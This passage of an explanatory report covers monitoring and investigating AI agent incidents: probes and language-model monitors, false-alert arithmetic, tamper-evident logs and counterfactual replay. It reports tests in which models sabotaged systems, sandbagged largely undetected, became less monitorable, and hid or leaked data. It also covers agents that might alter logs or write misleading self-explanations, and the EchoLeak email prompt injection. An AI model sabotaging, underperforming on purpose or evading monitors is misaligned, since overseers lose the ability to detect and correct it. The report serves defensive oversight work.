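The windowed probe handled long texts almost as well as a probe trained on them, and took much less compute to train. But it missed a quarter of the attacks in which the intent emerged over several turns, and 42 per cent of those written to be hard to recognise.

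These rates also depend on the thresholds, which Kramár and colleagues chose by minimising a weighted average of the error rates on a separate set of examples. A false alert on ordinary traffic had a weight of 50, a missed attack 5, and a false alert on a harmless security question 2. They chose these weights because real attacks are rare and false alerts disrupt ordinary users. A bank that set different weights would get different miss rates from the same probe.

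On the weighted measure, Gemini 2.5 Flash had a lower error (2.04 per cent) than the windowed probe (2.64 per cent), although Kramár and colleagues say in places that their probes beat the language models. Elsewhere they call the two "comparable", which is a safer description, especially as many of the results have wide error bars.

Familiar words in an unfamiliar setting can also mislead a probe. One probe from McKenzie and colleagues rated a question about collecting a food delivery through "emergency exit doors" as high-stakes, then rated it low-stakes when they deleted "emergency". GPT-4o also labelled both the training and the test examples, so the probe may have learned GPT-4o's criteria for high stakes, although human reviewers mostly agreed with its labels.

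A model update can cause a further mismatch, because the new model may produce different activations for the same text. *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?* (2026) points out that a probe is tied to one version of the model and that earlier work had not systematically tested whether probes stay reliable after routine updates. Operators should therefore retest every probe whenever the weights change.

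*Same Probe, Different Numbers* (2026) trained 768 probes, tested them under different batch sizes and levels of numerical precision, and found that for a fixed prompt, the rounding differences in activations were too small to harm the probes. An investigator who still has the exact context and the right weights can therefore recompute a missing score with some confidence, even on a different server. But if the model writes a new answer during the rerun, a probe that reads answers will score different text.

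### Probes in use

Google DeepMind now uses probes to detect cyber misuse in publicly deployed versions of Gemini. Kramár and colleagues also tested a *cascade*, in which a probe scores every request. Requests that score below a lower threshold are allowed, those above an upper threshold trigger an alert, and those in between go to a language model. When about 8 per cent of requests went to the language model, Gemini Flash, the cascade had a lower error than either monitor alone, although the error bars overlap.

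OpenAI uses a similar arrangement for GPT-6 Astra, its most capable widely released model. According to the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), probes monitor the model's activations in higher-risk uses while it generates text. If they indicate that harmful content may be coming, the system pauses the text on the user's screen and runs a separate check on it. If the check confirms the harm, the system blocks the answer; otherwise, the text resumes. OpenAI trains and tunes these probes separately for each model.

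Researchers are also testing probes on misbehaviour by the model itself. In *Telling FIBS* (2026), probes trained to detect sabotage outperformed every text monitor that read only the model's actions. The probes did not need the model's written reasoning, which would be an advantage if that reasoning became less informative. The paper warns that false positives may be a problem in realistic use.

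### Language models that read other models

A language-model monitor receives part or all of an agent's transcript, along with instructions about what to look for. OpenAI tests three versions, which differ in what they read. A reasoning-only monitor gets the agent's inputs and its *chain of thought*, the text it writes to work through a problem before answering. An action-only monitor gets the inputs, outputs, tool calls and tool results. A full-context monitor gets both the reasoning and the actions, and is the version OpenAI uses for Astra.

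In the Harlow case, a reasoning-only monitor might see the assistant plan to pay the account on the invoice, which sounds normal. An action-only monitor would see the account number and the amount. Neither could detect that the number had changed without the supplier's earlier account details. More reasoning text would not help, so the firm should give the monitor its supplier register or an old invoice for comparison.

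Such a monitor can return a yes-or-no answer, a category or a score. OpenAI sorts possible misbehaviour by agents into 11 categories and gives each case a severity from 0 to 4. Severity 3 covers actions that a reasonable user would probably not expect and would strongly object to, such as deleting stored data without asking. Severity 4 covers actions that form part of a broader harmful plan.

Who responds to an alert depends on where the agent is running. Inside OpenAI, the most urgent alerts page security staff, who can stop the agent's work, and less urgent ones wait for review. For customers, the system can pause or end a conversation automatically. In some products, the user can read an explanation, review the agent's actions and decide whether to let it continue. A business can also have alerts sent to its own security team, which lets it keep them with its traces.

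The monitor runs alongside the agent and does not approve each action in advance, so a harmful action can finish before it responds. OpenAI also does not apply this monitoring to Astra in Chat Completions, an older API. In some uses of a newer API, the system can examine a request and send an alert, but it can't link requests into one task or pause that task. A customer who receives no alerts therefore needs to know which API each agent uses before concluding that nothing went wrong.

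### Current accuracy

A monitor's accuracy depends heavily on the kind of misbehaviour. In one test, OpenAI instructed Astra to attack a decoy system. The reasoning-only monitor caught every successful attack at first, but caught fewer once Astra was told the monitor existed. A full-context monitor caught them all, because the tool calls were plainly incriminating. In another test, OpenAI gave the model a real coding task and a secret instruction to sabotage the company's own systems. A full-context monitor tuned to catch as much as possible caught almost all of the sabotage, but OpenAI's production system sometimes failed to give the sabotage the top priority that would page security staff.

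Deliberate underperformance is much harder to detect. When OpenAI instructed models to answer test questions badly, the first layer of its production monitoring caught almost none of the cases on a multiple-choice test and fewer than half on a coding test. A wrong answer looks the same whether the model made a mistake or failed on purpose, so the model's actions provide little evidence.

OpenAI compared Astra with its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, in ordinary work by replaying 54,218 past coding tasks from its own staff and running the monitor on each model's replies. The monitor raised 34 flags at severity 3 for Astra (0.063 per cent of tasks) and 73 for Sol (0.135 per cent). Flags at severity 1 or 2 were far more common, at 13.62 per cent of tasks for Astra and 19.46 per cent for Sol. These figures include the monitor's false alarms and omit any misbehaviour it missed.

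### The decline in Astra's monitorability

*Monitorability* is how well a model's misbehaviour can be detected from the material the monitor is given. It depends on the model as well as the monitor, since a model that writes less of its reasoning gives the monitor less to read. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (3 September 2026) stated that Astra's monitorability was lower than GPT-5.6 Sol's.

The decline appeared in tests where a monitor answers questions about what a model did. In one kind, researchers add a hint to the task and the monitor judges whether it influenced the answer. In another, the monitor identifies the steps the model took to solve a problem. In a third, the monitor judges a property of the result, such as whether a program cheats its tests. OpenAI uses a single measure that combines the share of positive cases the monitor detects with the share of negative cases it clears, so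 a monitor cannot do well by flagging everything.

Astra scored lower than Sol at most reasoning lengths, both when the monitor read only the reasoning and when it read everything. Most of the gap arose because Astra writes shorter reasoning, sometimes none, and often leaves out the evidence the monitor needs. In several tests the gap largely closed when Astra reasoned for longer. It remained in two others, where the researchers' change to the task influenced Astra's answer but Astra gave a plausible reason unrelated to the change.

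Astra did better than Sol when the monitor read only actions. The improvement was partly real, because Astra's final answers more often acknowledged what had influenced them. But in one test, both models leaked the same confidential figures, and Astra did better only because it was worse at hiding them.

OpenAI also measured how well models follow instructions about the form and content of their own reasoning, since a model that can control this text could in principle make it misleading. For reasoning of 750 to 1,250 tokens, Astra complied 60.9 per cent of the time, compared with 16.1 per cent for Sol and 1.7 per cent for GPT-5.5. The UK's AI Security Institute found a similar increase in its own tests, from 48 to 93 per cent. It also estimated that, without writing any reasoning, Astra can solve mathematics problems that take a person about 31 minutes, compared with under four minutes for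 Sol, although exposure to the problems during training may have inflated that estimate. The institute did not test whether Astra evades monitors in practice.

Several findings make the decline less worrying. Much of the evidence on evasion comes from tests in which OpenAI told Astra to avoid detection. The company found no sign that Astra can hide complex reasoning inside unrelated text, and Astra broke security rules less often than Sol in its alignment tests. These are good reasons to expect fewer incidents, but they don't make the records of an incident easier to interpret. OpenAI says that if the trend continues in future models, it would soon be much less confident that its current monitors can detect many kinds of misbehaviour.

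*Monitoring Monitorability*, an earlier OpenAI study, had more encouraging results. It found that longer reasoning was generally easier to monitor and that reinforcement learning, a form of training by reward, did not materially reduce monitorability at the scale then in use. Astra's control over its reasoning, however, rose markedly during reinforcement learning. The findings concern different properties, so they don't contradict each other, but the later one makes the earlier one less reassuring about new models. The earlier study also suggested using a smaller model that reasons for longer, which can match the larger model's ability and be easier to monitor but takes more computation overall.

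Astra uses a *looped* design, which runs data through the same layers repeatedly and so can do more computation before writing a word. Some outside experts worry mainly about the precedent this sets for later models, rather than its effect on monitoring Astra's own reasoning. Fortune's *Reports OpenAI's Astra model uses a new more efficient AI architecture alarms* (2026) quotes Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, who argues that other companies may go further even if OpenAI does not. OpenAI says it is quite confident that the design does not explain Astra's greater control over its reasoning.

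Customers may see less of the model's reasoning than OpenAI does, because OpenAI often gives them a summary instead of the full text. The AI Security Institute found that up to 80 per cent of these summaries were missing from long simulated cyber tasks. A firm that uses Astra should therefore base both its monitoring and its records on tool calls and results.

### Why most alerts are false

Even an accurate monitor produces mostly false alerts when harmful cases are rare. Suppose a service receives a million requests, of which 10 are harmful. The monitor detects 90 per cent of harmful requests and wrongly flags 0.1 per cent of harmless ones. It raises nine true alerts and about 1,000 false ones, so fewer than one alert in 100 is true.

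The share of alerts that are true, known as the precision, is:

precision = *s* × *r* / (*s* × *r* + *f* × (1 − *r*))

Here *s* is the share of harmful requests the monitor detects, *f* is the share of harmless requests it flags, and *r* is the share of all requests that are harmful. When *r* is this small, improving *s* barely helps, because even a monitor that caught all 10 harmful requests would still raise 1,000 false alerts.

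A second check helps much more. Suppose it keeps 90 per cent of the true alerts and 1 per cent of the false ones, and its errors are independent of the first monitor's.

| Stage | True alerts | False alerts | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| First monitor | 9 | About 1,000 | 0.9% |
| After an independent second check | About 8 | About 10 | 45% |
| After a second check that keeps 30% of the false alerts | About 8 | About 300 | 2.6% |

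At five minutes per alert, staff would need 84 hours to review the first monitor's output and about 90 minutes to review what remains after an independent second check. The last row shows what can happen when the two checks share a weakness. If both react to the word "emergency", the second will confirm many of the first one's mistakes. A firm should test the second check on alerts from the first, not on fresh examples, and give it different evidence where possible. In the Harlow case, comparing the account number with the supplier register would be a better second check than having another language model read the same reasoning.

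Published accuracy figures can hide this problem because test sets usually contain a far higher proportion of harmful cases than real traffic does. McKenzie and colleagues used datasets that were half high-stakes and half low-stakes. On such data, if a probe detects 43 per cent of high-stakes cases and flags 1 per cent of the others, about 98 per cent of its alerts are correct. If only 10 requests in a million were high-stakes, the same probe would raise about four true alerts and 10,000 false ones. For this reason, McKenzie and colleagues recommend probes mainly as a first filter.

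OpenAI's severity ratings show the same effect at the extreme. The monitor had only ever assigned severity 4 by mistake or in artificial tests that the company ran to check it.

Establishing a low false-alert rate also takes many examples. Ruling out a rate above 0.1 per cent takes about 3,000 harmless requests without a single alert, by the same 3/*n* bound that applies to nightly tests. Measuring missed cases in live use is harder. In the example, the monitor passed about 999,000 requests, one of them harmful, so a random review of 10,000 has only a 1 per cent chance of including it. Detection rates therefore usually come from constructed tests.

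### What to keep when an alert fires

Many monitoring systems are designed to prompt an immediate response, and an alert labeled only "high risk" may be enough for that. But an investigator who opens the case a month later needs to know what the monitor read and how it produced its result.

| Record | What it lets an investigator establish |
|---|---|
| Preceding context | Whether the flagged words came from the user, a document, a tool or the model |
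| Raw score, by token or step if available | Whether the case was borderline, and where in the conversation the score rose |
| Threshold in force | Why the alert fired then, and whether it would fire today |
| Monitor version | Which probe weights, layer and combining rule produced the score, or which model and instructions |
| Build manifest identifier | Whether the monitor was examining the model it had been trained and tested on |
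| Second check and response, with times | Who or what confirmed the alert, and what the agent did before anyone intervened |

Preserving the context takes the most preparation, because the harness may have discarded part of it before the alert fires. The firm can keep recent contexts in a temporary store and have each alert trigger a copy of the whole task into protected storage. Copying should continue until the task ends, since the agent may keep acting while staff decide what to do.

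A firm should record each raw score together with the threshold in use at the time. If the firm raised its threshold from 0.80 to 0.90 in April, a request that scored 0.85 would have triggered an alert in March but not in May. Without the scores, the drop in alerts could be mistaken for a drop in suspicious requests. For a language-model monitor, the firm should keep the complete response and the monitor's instructions and sampling settings, because a rerun may give a different answer.

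The firm should also log scores that didn't trigger an alert, since they take up little space and can show that scores rose gradually over several weeks. It should record what the monitor covered and when it was down, so that investigators of an incident with no alert can tell whether the monitor gave the conversation a low score or never examined it. Investigators of the 2026 agent incidents had to deal with both missed and late alerts.

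### A score is a lead

A probe's score can differ from the probability of harm. McKenzie and colleagues found that their probes were imperfectly calibrated, so scores did not reliably match the actual share of high-stakes cases. Even a calibrated probe needs a correction if harmful cases are rarer or more common in live traffic than in its training data. If a probe is calibrated on data that was half harmful, a score of 0.99 means odds of 99 to 1 in favour of harm. When only one live request in 100,000 is harmful, the odds before seeing the score are 1 to 99,999. Multiplying the two gives odds of about 1 to 1,010, or a probability of roughly 0.1 per cent.

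A probe can also separate test examples very well without having learned what its name suggests. *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies* (2026) cites work in which an AUC of 0.998 did not establish that a probe was identifying malicious content. The probe may have learned some other feature that the malicious examples happened to share. The paper therefore audits the step from score to alarm separately, including what counts as one alarm, whether there is enough data to support the threshold, and whether the result holds under new conditions.

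Language-model monitors make similar mistakes. Their written explanations can make them sound more certain, but these are only the monitors' interpretations of the transcript. OpenAI found that one monitor wrongly flagged Sol for cheating on coding tasks because Sol's reasoning mentioned temporary shortcuts, some of which Sol had later removed.

Neither kind of score can establish intent. In the Harlow case, the assistant handled the forged invoice as an ordinary bill, so a probe for deception could fail to flag the payment. *Telling FIBS* acknowledges that its probes can be only as accurate as the model's own belief. A fraud probe might instead give a high score to c2, the context that preceded the payment, because of the invoice's wording. An investigator could check this by replacing the forged invoice with a genuine Harlow invoice and scoring c2 again. If the score fell, the forged invoice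 had triggered the alert, but the investigator would still need the email records and the bank's help to find out who forged it.

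## Making records hard to alter unnoticed

An investigation of the Harlow payment would rely on traces, build manifests, test results and monitor scores, all of which someone could edit. Preventing every edit is hard, but a firm can arrange its records so that an edit creates a mismatch that someone else can find. A log with this property is called *tamper-evident*.

### Who might change a record

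| Who | Possible reason | Opportunity |
|---|---|---|
| An outsider | To hide a fraud or a break-in | A stolen password or a compromised server |
| An employee | To hide a mistake, or a part in the fraud | Ordinary access to the log storage |
| The company that runs the agent | To avoid liability to a customer or regulator | Control of every machine, key and backup |
| The agent | To follow an injected instruction, or to avoid detection | Permission to edit files or run commands where the log is stored |

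Sardianos and colleagues also consider an agent that expects an investigation and writes misleading explanations of its own actions. Protecting the log doesn't help against these explanations, because it preserves them along with everything else.

### Hash chains

In a *hash chain*, the logging software calculates a hash for each record from the record itself and the hash before it:

*h*ᵢ = H(*h*ᵢ₋₁ || recordᵢ)

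The symbol || means joining two pieces of data end to end. A real log would use a hash function such as SHA-256, which produces 32 bytes, but this example uses a toy function that is easier to check by hand. It multiplies the previous hash by 31, adds the last four digits of the number of the account the assistant paid, and keeps the last three digits of the result. The previous hash is zero for the first entry.

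Suppose the log contains three payments, and the second went to the forged Harlow account, 4471. An employee later changes that number in the log to 2093, Harlow's real account, so that the payment looks normal.

| Record | Account paid | Hash in the log | Hash recalculated after the edit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6120 | 120 | 120 |
| 2 | 4471, changed to 2093 | 191 | 813 |
| 3 | 3305 | 226 | 508 |

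Anyone who recalculates the second hash gets 813, which doesn't match the 191 in the log. If the employee replaces 191 with 813, the third hash no longer matches, because the software calculated it from 191. With the toy function, the employee could use 5471 instead, which gives the same hash as 4471. With SHA-256, nobody knows a practical way to find such a substitute.

But an employee who can rewrite the whole log can also quickly recalculate every later hash. The chain is then consistent again and ends in 508. To notice the change, someone must have kept the original final value, 226, where the employee can't alter it. They can also use that copy to detect whether the employee has deleted the last record. The shorter chain would still be valid, but it would no longer end in 226.

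*aiAuthZ* (2026), a design that moves an agent's permission checks to a separate machine, therefore lets operators fetch the latest hash and store it in an outside system that accepts additions but no changes. If the operator is under suspicion, another organisation has to hold the copy. *A Black Box for Agentic Processes* (2026) points out that outsiders still have to trust the operator if the operator runs the append-only log.

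An intruder can still alter, unnoticed, any records written since the firm last sent a hash outside the firm. If an agent writes one record a second and the firm sends out the latest hash every 1,000 records, the intruder can rewrite up to about 17 minutes of history.

### Keys that change with every entry

Schneier and Kelsey (1999), in *Secure Audit Logs to Support Computer Forensics*, addressed the case of a logging machine that an attacker might later take over. Their method, first published in *Cryptographic Support for Secure Logs on Untrusted Machines* (1998), adds a secret key to the hash chain. The logging machine and a trusted machine both start with the key *A*₀. For each entry, the logging machine uses the current key to calculate an authentication code, then replaces the key with its hash and erases the old one:

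*A*ⱼ₊₁ = H(*A*ⱼ)

Nobody can run the hash function backwards, so an intruder who breaks in at three o'clock can't calculate the two o'clock key or forge the codes on earlier entries. The trusted machine still has *A*₀, so it can calculate every key and check the whole log.

Schneier and Kelsey acknowledged that an intruder controls everything the machine writes after the break-in. Cryptography can't prevent entries from being deleted, and it can reveal the deletion only when the two machines next communicate. If their connection is constant, fast and secure, the logging machine can send each entry to the trusted machine as soon as it is written. Most firms that run agents have such a connection and should use it. The method also doesn't protect against whoever runs the trusted machine, since *A*₀ is enough to forge the entire log.

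They suggested that machines with different owners periodically record each other's latest hashes in their own logs. To go unnoticed, someone who rewrites one log then also has to rewrite the others.

### Merkle trees

To prove that one record belongs to a hash chain, a company has to supply all the records or hashes between that record and a trusted value. A *Merkle tree* makes the proof much shorter. With eight records, the software first hashes each one to get *h*₁ to *h*₈. It then hashes these in pairs, so that *h*₁₂ = H(*h*₁ || *h*₂), and so on. Hashing those results in pairs gives *h*₁₂₃₄ and *h*₅₆₇₈, and hashing these two together gives a value called the root. A change to any record changes the root.

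Suppose an auditor holds the root and wants to check that record 3 is in the log. The company sends the record with an *inclusion proof*, which consists of *h*₄, *h*₁₂ and *h*₅₆₇₈. The auditor hashes record 3, combines the result with *h*₄ to get *h*₃₄, combines that with *h*₁₂ to get *h*₁₂₃₄, and combines that with *h*₅₆₇₈. If the final hash equals the root, the record is in the log and nobody has changed it. The other seven records can stay private.

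Doubling the number of records in the log adds one hash to the proof. For a log of 2³⁰ records, about a billion, the proof needs 30 hashes of 32 bytes each, or 960 bytes.

A *consistency proof* shows that a company has only added to its log. If the log had four records yesterday and has eight today, yesterday's root was *h*₁₂₃₄. The company now sends *h*₅₆₇₈, and the auditor checks that the two hashes combine to give today's root. If they do, the first four records are still there, unchanged and in the same order. For logs of other sizes, the proof needs a few more hashes, but at most 31 for a billion records.

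Crosby and Wallach (2009), in *Efficient Data Structures for Tamper-Evident Logging*, built a log of this kind and tested it on 80 million system events. A proof that a randomly chosen event was in the log took about 3 kilobytes, compared with 800 megabytes for a hash chain. The prototype handled 1,750 events a second on one processor core, and 10,500 when another machine did the signing.

They also extended the tree to show that search results are complete. In a payments log, each point in the tree could record the size of the largest payment beneath it, and the hashes would protect these figures too. An investigator who asked for all payments above €1,000 could then confirm that the branches left out of the answer contained no such payments.

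The largest use of such trees is Certificate Transparency, a system of public logs for the certificates that browsers use to check a website's identity. Website owners can search the logs for certificates they never requested. *RFC 9162* (Laurie, Messeri and Stradling), which specifies the system's second version, warns that a dishonest log could show different trees to different people. Because each tree would be valid on its own, the RFC says users have to treat each log as a trusted third party.

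In Crosby and Wallach's design, the log's users pass the roots they receive to auditors, who compare them and demand consistency proofs. They insist that a log is tamper-evident only if someone audits it. For example, a firm that emails its daily root to an insurer gains little if the insurer never checks that each root is consistent with the one before.

### Signatures, timestamps and storage

A firm can sign log entries, but if the private key is on the agent's machine, an intruder or the agent may be able to sign false records with it. The logging service should therefore keep the key elsewhere. In *aiAuthZ*, the software that runs the agent has no keys.

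A signature alone doesn't show when someone made it. To record the time, the firm can send a record's hash to a timestamp authority, which returns a signed statement containing the hash and the time. The authority never sees the record. The firm then can't write a replacement in June and pass it off as a record from March. But it could write two versions in March, have both timestamped, and later produce whichever one suits it. A published Merkle root makes this harder because it commits the firm to a single version of the log. *NovaFabric* (2026) combines these methods for agents, with a signature over the record of a whole session, a trusted timestamp and a separate Merkle log for each customer.

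The outside copy can go to a timestamp authority, a transparency log or a public blockchain. Bindschaedler, Botha and Siebenbrunner (2026), in *Agent Flight Recorder*, recommend a blockchain only for disputes between organisations that never agreed on a neutral party. For internal audits, they consider a hash chain and write-once storage enough. In every case the outside copy is only a hash, so it can show that a log existed but can't restore the records if the company loses them.

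Write-once storage makes records difficult to delete. Schneier and Kelsey mention write-once disks and paper printouts, and recall that Cliff Stoll attached a printer to a networked computer for this reason. Many current products use ordinary disks and block deletion in software, so an insider with full privileges and physical access may be able to get around the restriction. The firm should therefore keep an outside copy of the latest hash even if its storage is supposed to be permanent.

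Separate credentials limit what any one person or program can do. The assistant's account should be able to add records but not change or delete them, and a different team from the one that runs the assistant should administer its log. This protects against a dishonest employee, though not against a company whose managers control both teams.

### Recorders outside the agent's reach

None of these methods helps if the agent's own software writes false records. *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (Zhao, 2026) cites an experiment in which researchers planted 28 omissions and fabrications in the log that an agent's harness kept about itself. The log's hash chain detected none of them, while a log kept outside the harness revealed all 28.

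HANSARD, which Sardianos and colleagues designed to address this problem, treats everything the agents run on as untrusted and allows contact with the evidence system only through recorders at the five points described earlier. The recorders keep their signing keys in protected hardware and number the entries in each channel. If entry 43 arrives after entry 41, the system immediately raises an alarm about the missing entry. The recorders also build hash chains and continuously publish Merkle roots to a transparency log.

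The recorders label each passage of context with its source, and the agent can't change the label. In the Harlow case, the account number would stay marked as coming from an untrusted email. If the assistant saved the number to long-term memory without a recorded check, the system would raise an alert.

Each organisation would publish its own roots but disclose records only under legal process, along with their inclusion proofs. The bank could then show that its payment record was authentic without revealing the rest of its log.

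A gap in the numbering appears only if the recorder numbered the missing event, so a recorder under the company's control could omit an event without leaving a gap by never numbering it. Sardianos and colleagues accept that no design can defeat a dishonest recorder within one organisation, and that the best hope of exposing one is a conflict with another organisation's records. They have not built HANSARD, which they call "an architecture, not a system".

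Bindschaedler and colleagues built their recorder in about 1,500 lines of code. Each record contains the proposed action, the policy checks, any human approval, the command that ran and its effects, along with the sources, code versions and delegations involved. The recorder links the records in a hash chain, builds a Merkle tree for every 100 records and sends its root to a public blockchain. To test the recorder, the team tampered with a log of 10,000 artificial events at ten positions. The table gives the number of attempts detected.

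| Tampering | Hash chain | Chain and Merkle trees | Chain, trees and outside copy of the roots |
|---|---|---|---|
| Editing a record | 9 of 10 | 10 of 10 | 10 of 10 |
| Deleting a record | 9 of 10 | 10 of 10 | 10 of 10 |
| Swapping the order | 10 of 10 | 10 of 10 | 10 of 10 |
| Writing a second, consistent version | 0 of 10 | 0 of 10 | 10 of 10 |

The chain missed changes to the last record because each record stored only the hash of the one before it, so no later record held the last one's hash. The bottom row matters most because it represents the employee who recalculates every later hash. The recorder never detected this without an outside copy.

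The complete system took a median of 47.6 microseconds per record, compared with 20.3 for plain logging, so the extra time is negligible next to a typical tool call. Replays of five real runs by a coding agent also showed only a small delay, but the runs contained just 38 events. Bindschaedler and colleagues say they did not aim for completeness, and their recorder misses any action that bypasses it. They suggest running the tool gateway on trusted hardware so that outsiders can check that its code is unmodified, but they have not built this.

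### Intact records that are false or incomplete

All these methods can show that a record has not changed since a certain time, but not that it was true when the software wrote it or that the log includes everything that happened.

Suppose the payments firm claims that a person approved every payment in March, and supports this with a signed log of 60 approved payments. If the assistant also made a 61st payment without approval and never logged it, the log would look the same. Zhao uses this kind of argument to prove that no reliable test can confirm such a claim from the agent's own log. Signatures, hash chains and outside copies don't help, because they cover only entries that were logged.

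An auditor can fill the gap with the bank's own statement, and should compare it with the log in both directions. A payment that appears only on the statement suggests an omission from the log, while one that appears only in the log may be an invention or a failed transfer. If the log had given Harlow's real account number from the beginning, its hash chain would be valid, but the bank's statement would expose the false entry by showing that the payment went to the account ending 4471.

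One unapproved payment is enough to disprove the firm's claim, provided the record of approvals is complete. To support the claim, the firm needs independent records that would reveal any unapproved payment, such as those from a payment gateway that the assistant can't bypass.

A second record may still leave questions open. In a teaching example constructed by Zhao, an agent's signed log lists three emails, while the mail gateway recorded four. The agent may have sent the fourth, or a person may have sent it from the same account. Giving the agent its own account would have settled this. The server that stored approvals had also lost an hour of its log, so the lack of a recorded approval for another message doesn't show that nobody approved it.

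Both records also have to contain the relevant details. Zhao notes that a September 2026 draft standard for agent identity requires tamper-evident audit records, but its minimum fields omit details such as a message's recipient. A log with only those fields could show that the assistant requested a payment, but not which account it tried to pay.

Payments and emails usually leave a record with someone else. When an agent deletes an internal file or changes a colleague's permissions, there may be no outside record. The firm then has to create one, for example by sending such actions through another team's gateway, which keeps its own log.

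## How an investigation gets from records to causes

A complete, untampered trace shows that the payments assistant sent €1,840 to a forged account, but not what caused the payment. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) warns that a firm without a sound way of finding causes can attach a precise record to the wrong explanation. Investigators therefore first preserve the evidence, decide how much to examine, build a timeline and check the records for gaps. They then list rival causes, test them and report how confident they are in each finding. Few of these stages have settled procedures for AI systems, and *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (2026) calls incident analysis in AI safety nascent.

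### Stopping the harm without destroying the evidence

Staff who discover a fraudulent payment will want to shut the assistant down. That prevents further payments, but it also erases the server's memory, the list of pending tasks and any context the harness hasn't saved. If they leave the assistant running to preserve this state, it may pay another forged invoice or overwrite its own notes.

The firm can often avoid choosing between preventing harm and preserving evidence by removing the agent's power to act before stopping the agent. In the Harlow case, staff would first ask the bank to block the assistant's credential. They would then pause the process, copy its memory, its disk and the retrieval store, and then shut it down. They should log the time of each step, because a blocked credential produces error messages that enter the agent's context and may change what it does next. If the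 agent is causing serious harm through channels that nobody has identified, staff should stop it at once and accept the loss of evidence. The firm should decide in advance which agents and harms justify an immediate stop.

Automated responses can make the conflict worse. *AIR* (2026) describes a system that detects an incident, contains it, restores the environment to a safe state and writes a rule to prevent a repeat. Its evaluation measures how well each step works, but not how much evidence survives. Restoring a server can overwrite the files an investigator needs, so a firm that uses such a system should have it take a snapshot first. A firm that uses a provider's model can't pause the provider's chips and has to rely on its own logs.

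### Scope, timeline and gaps

An investigation of one payment can easily be too narrow, so the firm should search for other payments to the account ending 4471, other invoices from the same sender and other agents that read the same email. It should also look at payments the same build made to suppliers whose account details had recently changed. These searches show whether the firm is dealing with one forged invoice or a weakness that several people have exploited.

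The timeline combines the agent's trace with the bank's records, the email server's log, the build manifests and the results of scheduled tests. Clocks on different machines may differ. If the assistant's clock is three minutes behind the policy server's, the payment can appear to precede the check that allowed it. Investigators can estimate the difference from an event that both machines recorded, and use parent and call identifiers to work out the order of steps within the task.

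Besides comparing the trace with outside records, investigators have to distinguish a recorded absence from a missing record. Yun and colleagues include this distinction in their scoring. If an agent's saved list of sources is present but empty, the investigator may report that the agent cited nothing. If the record contains source labels but not the table they refer to, the question usually remains open. An approval field that contains "none needed" supports a finding about the firm's rules, while a blank field may mean only that the recorder failed.

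### What an analyst needs to know

*Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) adapts methods from aviation and other safety-critical industries, where investigators treat an accident as the result of a chain of causes. It divides the causes of agent incidents into three groups and identifies the information that would help confirm a cause in each group.

| Factors | Examples | Useful information |
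|---|---|---|
| System | Training data, learning methods, system prompt, harness | Documentation, change logs, code and logs from each component |
| Contextual | Ambiguous task, faulty tool, misleading or hostile text | User prompts, outside information, and the version, permissions and state of each tool |
| Cognitive | Overlooking an input, misunderstanding it, choosing badly, carrying out a plan wrongly | Reasoning text, responses, actions and timestamps |

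The "cognitive" group describes flaws in an agent's observable behaviour and doesn't assume a human-like mind. In the Harlow case, the assistant may have failed to compare the invoice with earlier ones, or it may have noticed the new account number and paid anyway. Either flaw would lead to the same payment, but each suggests a different fix.

The usual logs omit some of this information. Ezell and colleagues recommend recording how the agent got access to a tool and the tool's state before, during and after the agent uses it. Screenshots of an agent's browser, for instance, may not show that someone accepted a data-collection policy in an earlier session.

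EchoLeak, a vulnerability that researchers found in Microsoft 365 Copilot in 2025, illustrates why investigators need private records. An email containing hidden instructions could make the assistant disclose confidential data. Public information showed that Copilot's software had neither filtered the email nor blocked the disclosure, but not whether the model had failed to distinguish the hidden commands from a user's request or had distinguished them and complied anyway. To find out, and to judge whether Microsoft's patch was adequate, investigators would need the activity logs, the model's reasoning text and the change logs for Copilot's defences.

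### Rival causes

Investigators should list the possible causes before they examine any one closely, because a suspicious document can easily distract them from a build change made the same day. Dehghantanha and Homayoun include a null hypothesis in their list, that a model working as its developer intended produced a harmful result without any attack.

| Possible cause | Evidence that would point to it | A test that helps separate it from the others |
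|---|---|---|
| Poisoned training data | The behaviour began with a new model and occurs without suspicious text in the context | Run the same contexts on the previous model, then search the new training data |
| Injected instructions | The context contains commands from an email, web page or tool result | Delete only the commands and sample again |
| Corrupted retrieval | A passage differs from its approved version, or the search returned the wrong one | Restore the earlier passage or search index |
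| Changed build | A manifest or scheduled test changed shortly before the incident | Restore one component at a time |
| Faulty permissions | A tool carried out an action that the policy should have blocked | Submit the same request to the policy check without using the model |
| Ordinary model error | The inputs, build and permissions were in order | Measure the error rate on similar, clean cases |

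An incident can have several causes. The Harlow invoice contained a false account number but no injected command. The assistant accepted the number without asking Ortiz, and Rule 12 allowed any payment below €2,000. Correcting any one of these three problems would probably have prevented the loss. The policy check correctly applied the rule as written, but the firm may still decide that the rule was a bad one.

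### Counterfactual replay

To test a suspected cause, investigators can remove or change one element of the stored context, sample the next output many times and compare the rates. Suppose another of the firm's agents emailed its supplier list to an outsider after the retrieval store returned an onboarding guide that someone had edited. The firm runs the agent 100 times from the stored context, and the agent sends the list in 40 runs. Without the guide, it sends the list in five.

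The difference is 35 percentage points. Its standard error, a measure of how much the difference would vary by chance between repeated experiments, is:

√(0.40 × 0.60/100 + 0.05 × 0.95/100) = 0.054

Adding and subtracting 1.96 standard errors gives a 95 per cent interval of roughly 25 to 45 points. The experiment therefore supports the claim that, in this build and with the rest of the context unchanged, including the guide made the agent much more likely to send the list.

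The firm can also calculate a minimum probability that the guide made the difference in the original incident. The list would have been sent anyway in at most five of every 100 runs, so the guide made the difference in at least 35 of the 40 runs that sent it, or 87.5 per cent. If both true rates were at the unfavourable ends of their 95 per cent intervals, this minimum would fall to about 64 per cent. The calculation assumes that the incident was an ordinary run of the same build from the same context. It doesn't show who edited the guide, which sentence mattered or whether the guide would affect other tasks.

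Removing the guide also shortens the context, which could affect the result, so the firm should run a third series with a harmless document of the same length in the guide's place. If the agent still sends the list in about 5 per cent of runs, the guide's content is responsible. The firm can then delete single sentences from the guide to find the one that matters. If it tries 20 documents or sentences, it should confirm any apparent effect with fresh runs, because one of the 20 could easily look important by chance.

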